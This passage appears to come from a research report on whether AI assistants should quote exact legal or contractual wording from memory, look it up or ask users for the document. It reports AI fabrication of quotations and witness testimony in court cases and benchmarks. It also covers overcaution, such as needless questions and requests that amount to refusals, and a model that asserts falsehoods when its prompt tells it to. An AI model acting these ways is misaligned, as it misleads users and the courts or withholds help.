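| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | Not tested |

At the shortest length, the median model fabricated answers to about a quarter of these questions, and only seven of the 35 models stayed below 10 percent. None of the 11 models tested at the longest length stayed below 10 percent, but several of the best performers, including GLM 4.5, were not tested at that length. Fabrication usually rose with length, and the exceptions were mostly weak models that also became worse at finding real facts.

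A model can be good at finding facts in a document and still invent ones that aren't there. At its most accurate setting, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90 percent of questions about facts in a single document, but it fabricated answers to 53 percent of the questions that had no answer. A user who tested it only on clauses that exist would overestimate its reliability. Setting the temperature to zero, as is often recommended for factual work, did not reliably minimize fabrication. A higher temperature led to less fabrication in 53 percent of the combinations of model, document length and hardware.

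These rates may not apply to today's leading assistants. Roig tested 35 models, none of them closed or newer than March 2026, and the questions required facts instead of exact wording. Still, the study shows why an assistant should confirm that a clause exists before quoting it, especially from a long file.

### Correct quotation is not sound reasoning

Some results that seem to show little benefit from supplying documents measure something other than quotation. For example, when Zubaer and colleagues gave seven open-weight models the statutes cited in the reference solutions, the models' exam essay scores rose by only 2 to 6 points.

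The statutes' wording did matter. When the researchers gave three of the models only the names of the provisions, scores changed by less than one point. But to write a good essay, a model must also identify the legal issues the facts raise, choose the relevant rules and apply them. Even with the text available, the essays cited at most 41 percent of the provisions in the reference solutions. A model could copy every statute perfectly and still write a poor legal opinion, so the small gain is weak evidence of how well it can quote a clause on request.

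Figures for commercial legal research tools also combine several kinds of error. Zubaer and colleagues report that an evaluation of three such tools, using data from 2024, found hallucination rates between 17 and 33 percent. These tools retrieve their own documents, so an error can begin with the search, the reading or the reasoning. The rates show that a retrieval system can still mislead lawyers, but they do not measure misquotation specifically, and they are now old.

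More recent evidence from Thailand also shows that access to the law does not ensure correct answers. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions drawn from court decisions. With a tool for searching the statutes in force at the time of each case, the best model scored 7.78 out of 10. The tool helped 27 models and made six worse. These scores are for legal answers, so they are not directly comparable with the hallucination rates above.

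### Making software do the copying and checking

The safest way to quote exactly is to have the model find the passage and ordinary software copy it. The model outputs a location, such as "clause 14.2" or a range of sentence numbers, and the software inserts the text from the file. Zhang and colleagues mention LongCite, a method that trains models to cite numbered sentences in a supplied document.

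Having software copy the passage directly from the file prevents the model from changing any words, though the model can still pick the wrong passage. Showing the clause number and heading with the text gives the user a chance to notice that error. The copy will also reproduce any mistakes in the file, such as a "60" that a scanner misread as "80".

*When Copying Is Hard* proposes a tool called CopyGen as a compromise for cases where the model must produce the words itself. CopyGen estimates when the model has started copying and how far the passage continues, then adjusts the scores where an error is likely. Averaged over the same three small models, it raised the rate of exact copies by about 35 percent of the original rate, which is useful but doesn't guarantee an exact copy.

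If the model writes the quotation, software can check it afterwards by searching the file for each passage in quotation marks. In the clinical study, this would have flagged about 25 of GPT-5.4's 960 quotations, few enough for the assistant to correct before the user saw them. If a second attempt also fails, the assistant can remove the quotation marks and label the text as a gist answer.

The program should search only the clause the assistant names. The DeepSeek-R1 answer that ran Articles 62 and 63 together would pass a search of the whole law but fail a search of Article 63 alone.

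Finally, the assistant should mark gaps, using an ellipsis where it has left words out and a note where a page is unreadable or the file ends before the requested clause. Software can also help find missing text by checking for jumps in the clause numbers or references to schedules that are not in the file. These checks don't show whether the omitted words matter, so a short clause is better quoted whole.

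### What a perfect match can miss

All of these checks compare the quotation with the file. None of them can tell whether the file is the right one.

Suppose the manager uploads last year's draft, in which clause 14.2 required 30 days' notice. The assistant can copy the clause exactly and the check will pass, even though the signed contract requires 60. The same thing happens if the manager uploads the signed contract but forgets a later letter in which both parties agreed to 90 days.

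In one of the Thai cases, an exact quotation from the wrong version of the statute would reverse the answer. A woman died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the statute then in force did not list siblings among the heirs. An amendment in 2015 added them. Quoting today's text accurately would therefore lead a model to the wrong answer, that the sister should have won.

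Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 50.7 percent cite law that has since changed. They also tested 13 open-weight models with the current text instead of the text that applied at the time. The models' scores fell by an average of 0.45 points out of 10 when an amendment had changed the rule itself, but did not fall when it had changed only the wording. In both cases, someone who needs to quote the old statute would still get the wrong words, and checking the section number would often not reveal the error because the number is the same.

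A different problem arises when a clause depends on a definition elsewhere in the contract. Clause 14.2 says that the manager's firm cannot terminate the contract "during the Initial Term", but the length of that term may appear only in clause 1. If the manager pastes in clause 14.2 alone, the assistant can quote it correctly but can't tell whether the firm may terminate now. The capital letters in "Initial Term" at least give the assistant a reason to ask for the definition.

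A partial excerpt may give no sign that text is missing. The manager might copy only "The Customer may terminate this Agreement on 60 days' written notice", which reads like a complete sentence, and miss the exception that follows. The assistant's quotation would match the supplied text exactly but leave out the exception.

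## What does wrong wording cost, and what does asking cost?

The clearest evidence of harm from invented wording comes from litigation. A lawyer who quotes a decision has to cite it, and the other side has every reason to check the quotation. When an assistant misquotes a user's contract, it usually does so in private, and if the mistake later costs the user money, nobody traces the loss to the exception the assistant left out.

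### Fabricated quotations in court

In December 2025, Rudy Renfer, an assistant United States attorney in North Carolina, was defending the Department of Defense in a lawsuit over a military health plan. He filed a brief opposing an attempt by the plaintiff, Derence Fivehouse, to add documents to the case. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina later compared the brief's quotations with the decisions cited as their sources (*Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense*, 2026).

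One of Renfer's quotations was nearly right. In a 2009 environmental case, an appeals court wrote that review of an agency's action "is typically limited to" the records available to the agency when it decided, then explained why environmental cases are often different. Renfer's version omitted "typically" and the explanation, which turned a usual practice into a fixed rule. Two other phrases he quoted, "mere allegations" and "must have considered", appear nowhere in the decision he cited for them, and elsewhere he cited page 296 of a decision that ends on page 295. The judge accepted in a footnote that Renfer's legal arguments were valid, so Renfer could presumably have made them without the false quotations.

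Fivehouse caught the errors himself. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Prosecutor Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing* reports that he had no lawyer, but Law360's *Judge Publicly Scolds 'Disgraced' Ex-Prosecutor For AI Errors* adds that he is a licensed attorney. Renfer first told the court that he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake, then admitted using AI under questioning in March 2026. He said he had panicked on 22 December after discovering that he had saved another document over his draft. He filed the brief the next day, a week before it was due. The judge cited news reports that the Justice Department fired him the day after the hearing. The judge reprimanded him publicly but did not fine him, reasoning that losing his job had cost him far more than the $1,000 to $6,000 fines other courts had imposed.

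It is unknown whether asking for the source would have prevented this, because the judge did not establish which tool Renfer used, what he typed, or whether the tool had any of the decisions in its context. If the tool had none and had asked for them, the delay would have been trivial for a government lawyer with a week to spare. But Renfer also skipped a check he knew he owed the court, and might have told the tool to continue without the decisions.

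The same lawsuit contains a rare documented case involving written rules rather than court decisions. An earlier order in *Fivehouse v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) lists a fabricated quotation from a federal regulation, 32 C.F.R. § 199.21(d), in two of Renfer's other briefs. The judge did not discuss these two briefs separately in the later order, so it isn't clear what the false words were or whether AI produced them. Federal regulations are free online, so an assistant with web access should have looked this one up without asking anybody.

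### Taking off the quotation marks

In a Delaware dispute over legal fees, a lawyer whose brief was found to contain false quotations responded by deleting the quotation marks. Will (2026), the judge in the case, describes what happened in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, filed a brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later, the defendants' lawyers told the court that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal principles. Rollo admitted the next day that he had used generative AI to revise the brief and had not checked its citations, and he filed a corrected version.

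The correction replaced false quotations with false descriptions. It still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the idea that people who manage a company's affairs almost always have a financial stake aligned with it. That decision is about using company money for personal benefit and doesn't contain the idea. The defendants' lawyers had to write to the court again to point this out. Rollo complained that they should have discussed the errors with him first, but Will replied that there was nothing to negotiate about false citations.

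This shows why replacing a doubtful quotation with its gist is risky. Removing the quotation marks is honest only if the assistant has good grounds for the description that remains. If a model invented the sentence, its meaning is as doubtful as its wording, so the assistant has to check both or leave the sentence out.

Rollo knew more about AI than most lawyers. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that he chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. He used the tool to draft and condense arguments and left a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations. In November 2026 the court fined him $2,500. According to a Ukrainian news report (InternetUA, *Навчав колег користуватися ШІ, а сам не перевірив його цитати*, 2026), the court did not penalize the firm, which already required experienced lawyers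 to check AI output and had trained more than 200 employees.

A search tool can fetch court decisions, but the published accounts don't establish which ones, if any, this tool had accessed. Rollo was also revising an argument, not requesting a passage word for word. To ask for the source, the tool would have had to detect that its smoother sentence now attributed something to a court and that it had no text to support the attribution.

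Lawyers with a database can make the same mistake if they check only that a case exists. In a New York case described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reminder* (2025), the lead lawyer had confirmed on LexisNexis, a legal database, that the cited decisions were real and relevant, but nobody had compared the quotations with the decisions word for word. Langham (2026) reports that after a similar incident, another firm began requiring its lawyers to back every quotation with a PDF of the decision, much as an assistant asks a user to provide the source document.

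One of the hundred largest American law firms paid more than $50,000, much more than Rollo, after a bankruptcy judge found fabricated citations and quotations in its filings, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *One of the 100 Biggest American Law Firms Pays >$50K* (2025).

### Invented testimony in a murder appeal

In a New Mexico case, ChatGPT invented material even though it apparently had a source document. Stephen Aarons, a lawyer appealing a client's murder conviction, needed an accurate account of the trial testimony. He told the state's supreme court that he had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary", according to *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

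The resulting brief contained testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, two of them police officers. It also attributed statements to three other people that they had never made, including an account of threats by the defendant and a description of the shooter's clothing. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) lists these fabrications from the court's order. The court itself discovered the false testimony, and in August 2026 it ordered Aarons to explain it.

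The following month, the court held Aarons in contempt, ordered him to pay $5,000 and referred him to a disciplinary board. It also struck every brief in the appeal and appointed a public defender to start again. Aarons's client, who is serving a life sentence, had done nothing wrong in the appeal but now has to wait longer for it. Aarons admitted he had not told the client about the false testimony or the proceedings against himself.

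Asking for the transcript would probably not have helped, since by Aarons's account ChatGPT already had one. The transcript may have been incomplete or badly garbled, in which case asking for the official record would have been the right reply. Otherwise, this is the same kind of failure as in the document tests, where models gave specific answers that the supplied files did not contain. A program that searched the transcript for each witness's name would have found the four invented ones in seconds.

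### Reports, policies and software

Outside the courts, errors come to light only if a reader checks. In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte delivered an A$439,000 report to an Australian government department. The report quoted two paragraphs from a Federal Court judge, Jennifer Davies, who never wrote them, and it misspelled her name. According to the newsletter dustincoledata's account of the case, the first person to open one of the report's citations did not work for Deloitte. The account doesn't establish whether the model had the judgment in its context. The judgment was public, so Deloitte's staff could have supplied it on request or opened it themselves.

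Disputes over private contracts and technical standards are much harder to find in public records. Parties can settle a dispute over a misquoted clause without telling anyone that an assistant was involved, and a builder who follows a misquoted standard may not discover the error for years. So the absence of famous cases is only weak evidence that such errors are rare.

In the nearest well-known case about a company's terms, Air Canada's support chatbot told a customer that he could travel first and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this and it refused to pay, but a tribunal ordered it to. The airline should have put the policy's text in the chatbot's context. Asking the customer for it would have made no sense, because Air Canada wrote the policy and the customer was relying on the airline to know it.

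In software, the names of packages must be exact. A package is ready-made code that a program downloads by name, and a nearly correct name is useless or harmful. In a study that dustincoledata summarizes, researchers had 16 models write 576,000 programs. Of the 2.23 million package recommendations in those programs, 19.7 percent were for packages that did not exist. Current models may well do better, but attackers have begun registering invented names and publishing their own code under them. In 2026, a researcher found 127 names that five models had all invented, 53 of which anyone could still register. Here again the programmer has nothing useful to paste in, and the assistant can avoid the error by checking the public list of packages.

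### How many court cases are there?

A public database kept by a researcher at the business school HEC Paris held 87 cases of court filings with fabricated citations when it opened in May 2025 and 1,822 by about August 2026, according to dustincoledata.

The total includes filings that cite cases which never existed, so it does not count misquotations separately. It also covers only fabrications that an opponent or a judge looked up, failed to find and put on record. The twentyfold rise in 15 months probably reflects more use of AI, more suspicious judges and more thorough data collection. The database does not show how many filings lawyers drafted with AI and got right, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

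The true number of false quotations in court must be higher. The judge in Renfer's case pointed out that some judges don't have time to check every citation, and that some clients can't afford to have a lawyer study each case the other side cites. Fivehouse had the training to study the cases himself.

Proving a quotation false can also take far longer than inventing it. In 2025, a man without a lawyer cited a real Delaware case for the sentence "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery". The judge in Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) searched that case and then others, in Delaware and elsewhere, and could not find the sentence in any of them. The sentence sounds like settled law, and a reader without access to case law would have had little reason to doubt it.

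More than half of the filings in the HEC Paris database came from people representing themselves. They have the most to gain from an assistant that knows the law, and they are less likely than lawyers to have a legal database to check its answers against.

### What it takes to fetch a document

These records contain little evidence about the harm of asking for a document. When an assistant asks but could have answered correctly from memory, the user may give up or go elsewhere, which produces no false quotation or court case. Counting incidents therefore understates the harm of asking.

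At the least, asking for the document delays the user. The manager needs only seconds to paste in clause 14.2 from a file, but may have to wait until tomorrow if the signed copy is in a filing cabinet at another office. The request also comes when the user least wants to stop. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a lawyer apologized to a federal judge in California for "phantom" quotations in a motion he had drafted with Anthropic's Claude because of "tight time constraints". A user under that pressure may be tempted to insist on an answer from memory.

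Some users will not come back with the document. That does little harm if they drop a minor question, but more if they drop an important one, such as whether a deadline has passed. They may also ask another assistant that readily answers from memory, in which case the first assistant's caution won't have protected them. An assistant can reduce this risk by immediately giving whatever answer it can support. It could tell the manager what notice clauses generally say and add that the exact period is in clause 14.2.

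Other users can't get the document at all, or would have to spend money, wait or take a risk to get it. A large engineering firm may already have paid for access to a technical standard that a self-employed electrician would have to buy. A tenant may have lost a lease signed years ago, so that only the landlord has a copy. Asking the landlord for it takes days and may reveal that the tenant is preparing a complaint.

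When a user has no copy, "please paste the clause" sounds much like a refusal. The assistant can be more useful by naming the document, suggesting who might have it and explaining which passage to look for. It could suggest that the tenant ask the letting agent for a full copy of the signed lease, including any later changes, and read the section on repairs first. This is slower than an instant answer, but it gives the tenant something to do next.

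### When sharing the document is a risk

A user may have the document but not be free to share it. The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers, published a summary of a case in which a lawyer uploaded confidential documents to a public AI platform, against department policy. As Brinsa recounts, two of the documents were under a protective order, which limits who may see material in a court case. Others contained employees' personal details, including medical information. The department detected the first upload, and the office referred the matter to a disciplinary unit.

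The summary doesn't name the platform. The office sometimes leaves facts out of its summaries to protect privacy or secrecy, according to the Justice Department's *Investigative Summaries* page. Nothing in Brinsa's account indicates that an AI assistant asked for the documents. But a routine request to "upload the full file" encourages the same conduct, especially from a user who assumes a program wouldn't ask for something it shouldn't have.

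Courts have begun to say when sharing material with an AI service violates a protective order. *Morgan v. V2X, Inc. Decision Sets Precedent on AI Disclosure in Discovery* (Smith, 2026), a post on a legal software company's blog, reports that the court barred the parties from uploading confidential material unless the provider's contract forbids using it to train models. *Don't Let AI Violate the Court's Protective Order* (Texas Lawyers' Insurance Exchange, 2026) warns lawyers that an upload may count as disclosure to a third party, even if they only wanted to save time.

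A user can break such an order without pasting anything. On 2 December 2026, a federal judge in Kansas ruled against Alan Tillman, who was representing himself in a trademark case brought by Airbnb. He had let Codex, an OpenAI program that can work with files on a user's computer, open a folder that held Airbnb's confidential files. Tillman argued that he had not uploaded the files because they never left his own drive. Robinson (2026) reports in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* that the judge held that giving the program access counted as submitting the files to it. The protective order had required him to certify certain safeguards in writing first, and he had not. Asking to search a user's folders can therefore expose more than asking for a single clause.

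People who share a document with an AI assistant also risk revealing what they say about it. On 10 February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege, which keeps a person's communications with their lawyer secret, did not protect documents that a defendant named Heppner had prepared with AI. Mondaq's *AI Is Not Your Lawyer* describes the ruling as a warning about public AI tools. According to Chapman's *Federal Court Rules That AI Generated Documents Are Not Protected by Privilege* (2026), the judge reasoned in part that Heppner, who had used Claude, voluntarily shared his prompts with a company whose privacy policy discloses that it collects them. The ruling concerned material he wrote with the tool's help, so it doesn't mean that pasting in a contract makes the contract public. But someone who pastes in a clause and adds "I think we broke this in March" may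 be creating evidence.

Asking for less text reduces the exposure. The manager can start by sharing all of clause 14.2, leaving out the prices and customer names elsewhere in the contract. The assistant can then ask for only the definitions the clause depends on, such as "Initial Term". It should also mention that users can black out names, and that those who aren't allowed to share the text can read the clause themselves while the assistant explains what to look for.

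### How people react

People tend to trust an answer that cites sources, even if the sources are bad. According to the newsletter dustincoledata, an experiment presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2025 found that citations raised people's confidence in answers, even when the researchers had taken the citations from the answer to a different question. People's confidence fell when they opened the citations and checked them. Quotation marks and a clause number could plausibly raise the manager's confidence in the same way, and the manager would then see no reason to look at the contract.

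In a 2026 study described in the same newsletter, people who saw only the reasoning in favour of an answer were about 1.7 times as likely to accept a wrong answer as people who saw both sides. They also rated the one-sided version as more helpful. If users prefer confident answers even when those answers mislead them, satisfaction ratings will make asking for the source look worse than it is. A user may give a fluent fabrication the highest rating and discover the problem weeks later.

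Neither experiment involved an assistant that declined to answer or asked for a document. The experiments can explain why invented wording goes unchecked, but they don't show how many people would fetch the text, how many would give up, or how quickly repeated requests would become annoying. All of this probably varies a lot with the document and why the person needs it.

### Who pays

The person who has to fetch the document is often not the one who suffers if the wording is wrong. The table gives typical cases, all invented.

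| User | What asking costs | Who suffers if the wording is invented |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer with a legal database | A few minutes | The lawyer, the client, the opponent and the court |
| Manager with the signed contract | Seconds, plus a check that the contract may be shared | The firm, which may stay bound to a contract it meant to end |
| Electrician without the paywalled standard | The price of the standard, or a trip to a library that has it | The electrician, and whoever lives in the building |
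| Tenant with no copy of the lease | Days, and a request to the landlord | The tenant, who may miss a deadline or give up a right |

Asking for the source barely inconveniences the lawyer, while much of the harm from a false quotation falls on other people, so there is a strong case for asking even if the lawyer finds it irritating. The judge in Renfer's case listed the harm to others: Fivehouse had to spend time showing that the quotations were false, and the court had to review the filing and decide what to do about it.

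The tenant's case is harder because asking is the greatest burden here, but a mistake can also do the most harm. No opponent or judge will check the wording before the tenant acts on it. If an assistant invents a clause giving the tenant 30 days to object when the lease allows 14, the only person likely to notice is the landlord, who gains by keeping quiet. The difficulty of getting the lease is a reason to help the tenant get it and to explain meanwhile how such clauses usually work. It doesn't justify guessing the number of days, because it doesn't make the guess any more accurate.

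## When should an assistant recite, look up or ask?

The right choice depends on how likely the assistant is to get the words wrong, how much harm wrong words would do, and how much trouble it is for the user to fetch the document. A short calculation combining all three shows that an assistant with the same chance of reciting a passage correctly should recite it for one user and ask another for the source if the harm or trouble differs enough between them.

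### Weighing a wrong quotation against a question

Let V be the value of the exact text to the user, and L the loss if the assistant presents altered text as exact. L should include losses to other people, such as the opponent and the court when a lawyer files a false quotation. Let p be the chance that a recitation is exact, q the chance that the user supplies the document when asked, and c the burden of asking, which is mostly the user's time.

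Reciting gains V if the words are right, which has probability p, and loses L if they are wrong, so its average value is pV − (1 − p)L. Asking gains V if the user supplies the document, which has probability q, and loses c whether or not they do, so its average value is qV − c.

Suppose V = 1, p = 0.9, q = 0.8 and c = 0.2. Asking is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the user is only curious, a wrong answer does little harm, so L might be 0.5. Reciting is then worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, and the assistant should recite. For a court filing, L might be 10. Reciting is then worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which is worse than asking or giving no answer.

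In this version, users who never supply the document get nothing, which makes the value of asking too low. The assistant can also give them a gist answer when it asks for the document. If that answer is worth 0.4 to each of them, it adds 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and raises the value of asking to 0.68.

If asking is worth 0.68, reciting is better only when the chance of an error is below (1 − 0.68) / (1 + L). The table shows this limit for four invented cases. The last column gives the longest passage worth reciting for a model that gets each token right 99.9 percent of the time.

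| Use of the text | L | Highest acceptable chance of error | Longest passage worth reciting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual curiosity | 0.5 | 21% | 239 tokens |
| A letter that a colleague will check | 2 | 11% | 112 tokens |
| A court filing | 10 | 2.9% | 29 tokens |
| A safety limit for a building | 100 | 0.3% | 3 tokens |

Even a very accurate model should therefore recite no more than a sentence or so for a court filing.

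With these numbers, asking for the document is better than just giving the gist only if more than a third of users would supply it. If fewer would, the assistant bothers too many people who have nothing to paste in.

The calculation also assumes that the assistant quotes perfectly from the document once the user provides it. If it makes a mistake in 3 percent of quotations, then in the lawyer's case asking is worth only 0.42, barely more than giving the gist alone. If it makes a mistake in 10 percent, asking is worth −0.2, which is worse than reciting, because the user has fetched the document for nothing. Having software copy the passage or check the quotation afterwards makes asking worth more.

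All these values are invented, and there is little evidence on what q and c are in practice. The calculation is more useful for showing which quantities could change the decision than for producing a precise score.

### Looking it up first

If the assistant can fetch an official text itself, it usually should, because the user gets the exact words without doing anything. Suppose a search finds the right text 95 percent of the time, finds nothing 4 percent of the time, and returns the wrong version unnoticed 1 percent of the time. Suppose also that the delay subtracts 0.02 from the value of looking it up, and that the assistant falls back on its next best option when it finds nothing. Looking the text up is then worth 0.86 for the court filing, compared with 0.68 for asking, and 0.96 for the curious user, compared with 0.85 for reciting.

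The result depends heavily on how the search fails. If the search returns the wrong version 4 percent of the time and finds nothing 1 percent of the time, instead of the reverse, its value for the court filing drops to 0.54 and asking is better. An assistant that looks up a statute should therefore check the date the text came into force and tell the user which version it is quoting.

Some requests still require the user's help:

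- **Private documents.** A web search won't find the manager's supply contract or a tenant's lease. If the user has connected a folder or email account and is free to share what is in it, the assistant can look there first.
- **Paywalled standards.** A search may find the title, the table of contents and a few quotations on forums, but those quotations may come from an older edition.
- **Drafts.** During a negotiation, the latest wording may exist only in an email that one side sent this morning.
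- **Unclear versions.** The assistant may be able to fetch every version of a statute and still not know which one applies. It then needs to ask when the events happened, which is easier to answer than a request for the text.
- **No web access.** The user may have switched search off, or the company that built the product may never have included it.

When web search is available but switched off, the assistant can suggest turning it on, which takes the user a few seconds. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) is a German-language page with the English text of a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to suggest enabling web search when it isn't certain that something it recalls is true and relevant.

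### A statute, a standard, a contract and a specification

The table applies the rule to four requests. In all four, V = 1, a gist answer is worth 0.4, and the values for search are the same as above. The other values are guesses about a typical user.

| Document | p | L | q | c | Recite | Ask | Look up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute on eviction | 0.7 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.80 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
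| Paywalled electrical standard | 0.4 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −5.60 | 0.28 | Not available |
| Private supply contract | 0 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −10.00 | 0.84 | Not available |
| Public software specification | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The assistant should look up the **statute**. A tenant who asks whether an email is enough to object to an eviction notice needs the current wording, and governments usually publish it for free. If the assistant has no web access, asking the tenant for the text is only slightly better than giving the gist from memory, because many tenants won't know where to find the statute. The assistant can help them find it by naming the law, the section and the official site that publishes it.

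For the standard, asking scores worse than giving the gist alone when the user is a self-employed electrician, who may have to buy the document. But an engineer at a large firm that already has a licence might have q = 0.9 and c = 0.1, which makes asking worth 0.84. The assistant often can't tell which user it has, so it can give the gist and add, "If you have the current edition, paste the clause and I'll go through it with you." This request is optional, so it doesn't delay the user. If it lowers c to 0.05, asking is worth 0.53 even for the electrician.

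The contract is the easiest case. Reciting the clause is better than asking for the document only if the chance of reciting it correctly exceeds 98 percent, and no model can come close to that for a contract it has never seen.

For the **software specification**, the assistant should look up the line if it can and recite it if it can't. The loss is small because many mistakes show up immediately. If the assistant misspells the name of a setting, the program fails and the programmer checks the specification. But a program may run well for months after a programmer confuses "MUST", which Internet standards use for an absolute requirement, with "SHOULD", which allows exceptions. If hidden mistakes like this raise L to 5, reciting drops to 0.4 and asking becomes better.

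### Writing a good source request

A good source request gives the user something useful immediately and makes the document as easy as possible to supply. For the manager, it might read:

> I don't have your supply contract, so I can't quote clause 14.2. Clauses like this usually set how far ahead you must give notice and in what form, but whether your notice is valid depends on the exact number of days and any exceptions. Could you paste the whole clause from the signed contract? If you don't have a copy, you could ask whoever arranged the signing, or the supplier. You can leave out names and prices.

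If the assistant names the signed contract, the manager is less likely to paste in last year's draft. Explaining why the wording matters gives the manager a reason to find the file instead of asking another assistant that will guess. The assistant asks for the whole clause because the exception may be in the last sentence, but not for the whole contract, to limit what the manager has to share.

When an assistant asks a user for a public text, it should name the official publisher and the edition or date it needs. A user with three editions of a standard can't tell from "Please paste section 12" which one to use.

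The request should also be short. In a small experiment by Lauritsen and Westermann (2025), in *In With the Old*, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had to ask users for details missing from letters and contracts. It asked too many questions, and still asked extra ones after the researchers told it to ask only for what the instructions required. For example, it asked how a tenant had contacted the landlord when it only needed to know whether the tenant had. Some of the extra questions were useful, but each one can make the user more likely to give up.

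Asking the right questions didn't guarantee a correct document either. One task used an employment contract template with fixed wording and blanks to fill in. GPT-4o asked for all the missing details in all five examples and invented no facts, yet only one of the five finished contracts followed the instructions. Five examples from an old model prove little about current assistants, but they are a reason to check the final text even after the user has supplied everything.

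### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish instructions for their models on when to ask and when to admit uncertainty. OpenAI's current Model Spec is dated 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the spec as a statement of how the company wants its models to behave, so the spec is a goal rather than a report of what they do.

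The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec is organized around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes an August update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises. For example, a question about clause 14.2 of a contract that ends at clause 13 has a false premise.

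In the October 2025 version, OpenAI tells models to weigh the harm from a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, a trade-off much like the one between L and c. It also tells them to try files and the web before asking the user. Models should usually attempt an answer and mention what information would improve it, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the task is too ambiguous or difficult with the information available.

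In OpenAI's examples, if a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, and offer to switch if the user meant another one. But if a user asks for the roster of "the Giants", the model may ask which team, since three well-known teams share the name.

OpenAI also ranks possible answers from best to worst: confident right, hedged right, no answer, hedged wrong and confident wrong. This ranking is sensible, but it can't settle whether to guess, because it doesn't measure how much worse one outcome is than another. Different scores can fit the same ranking and lead to different policies. Suppose a right answer gains one point and no answer scores zero. If a wrong answer loses half a point, a model should guess whenever it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses ten points, it needs about a 91 percent chance.

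The 2025 document also discourages unhelpful caution. OpenAI counts "This question is too hard for me" as a violation when a user asks a difficult mathematics question. For the well-known MD5 hash of "hello", OpenAI accepts a plain answer from memory and marks "If I remember correctly" as a minor fault. For the obscure hash of "gremlin", OpenAI wants the model to recommend a tool that computes the answer. This approach is close to having an assistant recite famous texts and look up the rest.

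These passages may have changed since. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. He reads the new one as telling models to seek clarification as needed. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A statute the model only half remembers would be a difficult case.

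Anthropic's rules for its Claude apps have changed more visibly. In the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, published in *System Prompts* (2026), Anthropic told the model to ask first only when it could not answer without the missing information, such as when a request mentions a missing attachment. Anthropic also told it to use any tool that could supply the information before asking the person to look it up, and to avoid asking more than one question per reply.

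The September prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 leaves out that section but keeps a shorter instruction to try to address even an ambiguous request before asking for clarification, and to check whether a file the user mentions is there. If Claude can't verify a specific figure, name or fact, it should say so when stating it. If it has no real basis for one, Anthropic wants it to say it doesn't know "rather than guessing".

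None of these rules is specifically about quoting a contract or a statute, so applying them to exact-wording requests takes some inference.

| What the developer states | What it probably implies for exact wording |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025: try files and the web before asking | Search the manager's connected files before asking for the contract |
| OpenAI, 2025: attempt an answer unless a wrong assumption would cost too much | Give the gist immediately, but don't recite a passage for a court filing |
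| Anthropic, April 2026: ask first if the request is unanswerable without missing information | Ask for clause 14.2 |
| Anthropic, September 2026: admit it when a fact can't be verified, and don't guess without a basis | Label a statute quoted from memory, and don't recite an unseen contract at all |

The last row allows reciting in more cases than the expected-value rule does. For example, a model could recite a statute for a court filing, admit that it can't verify the words, and still follow Anthropic's instruction.

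Another of Anthropic's rules forbids Claude to reproduce passages from books and articles, which could prevent it from quoting a source even when it knows the words. It is unclear how much of a technical standard Claude would quote, because the prompt doesn't mention standards, many of which are also under copyright.

The prompts cover only Anthropic's own apps. A law firm that builds a research tool on Claude through the API, the interface for outside software, writes its own instructions, which might discourage questions altogether. Models also don't always follow the published rules. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. In at least some circumstances, it more often follows system prompts that ask it to assert things it knows to be false. A published honesty rule is therefore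 weak evidence of how a model will behave in someone else's product, although following such prompts is a different failure from misremembering a clause.

### Can a model judge its own chance of being right?

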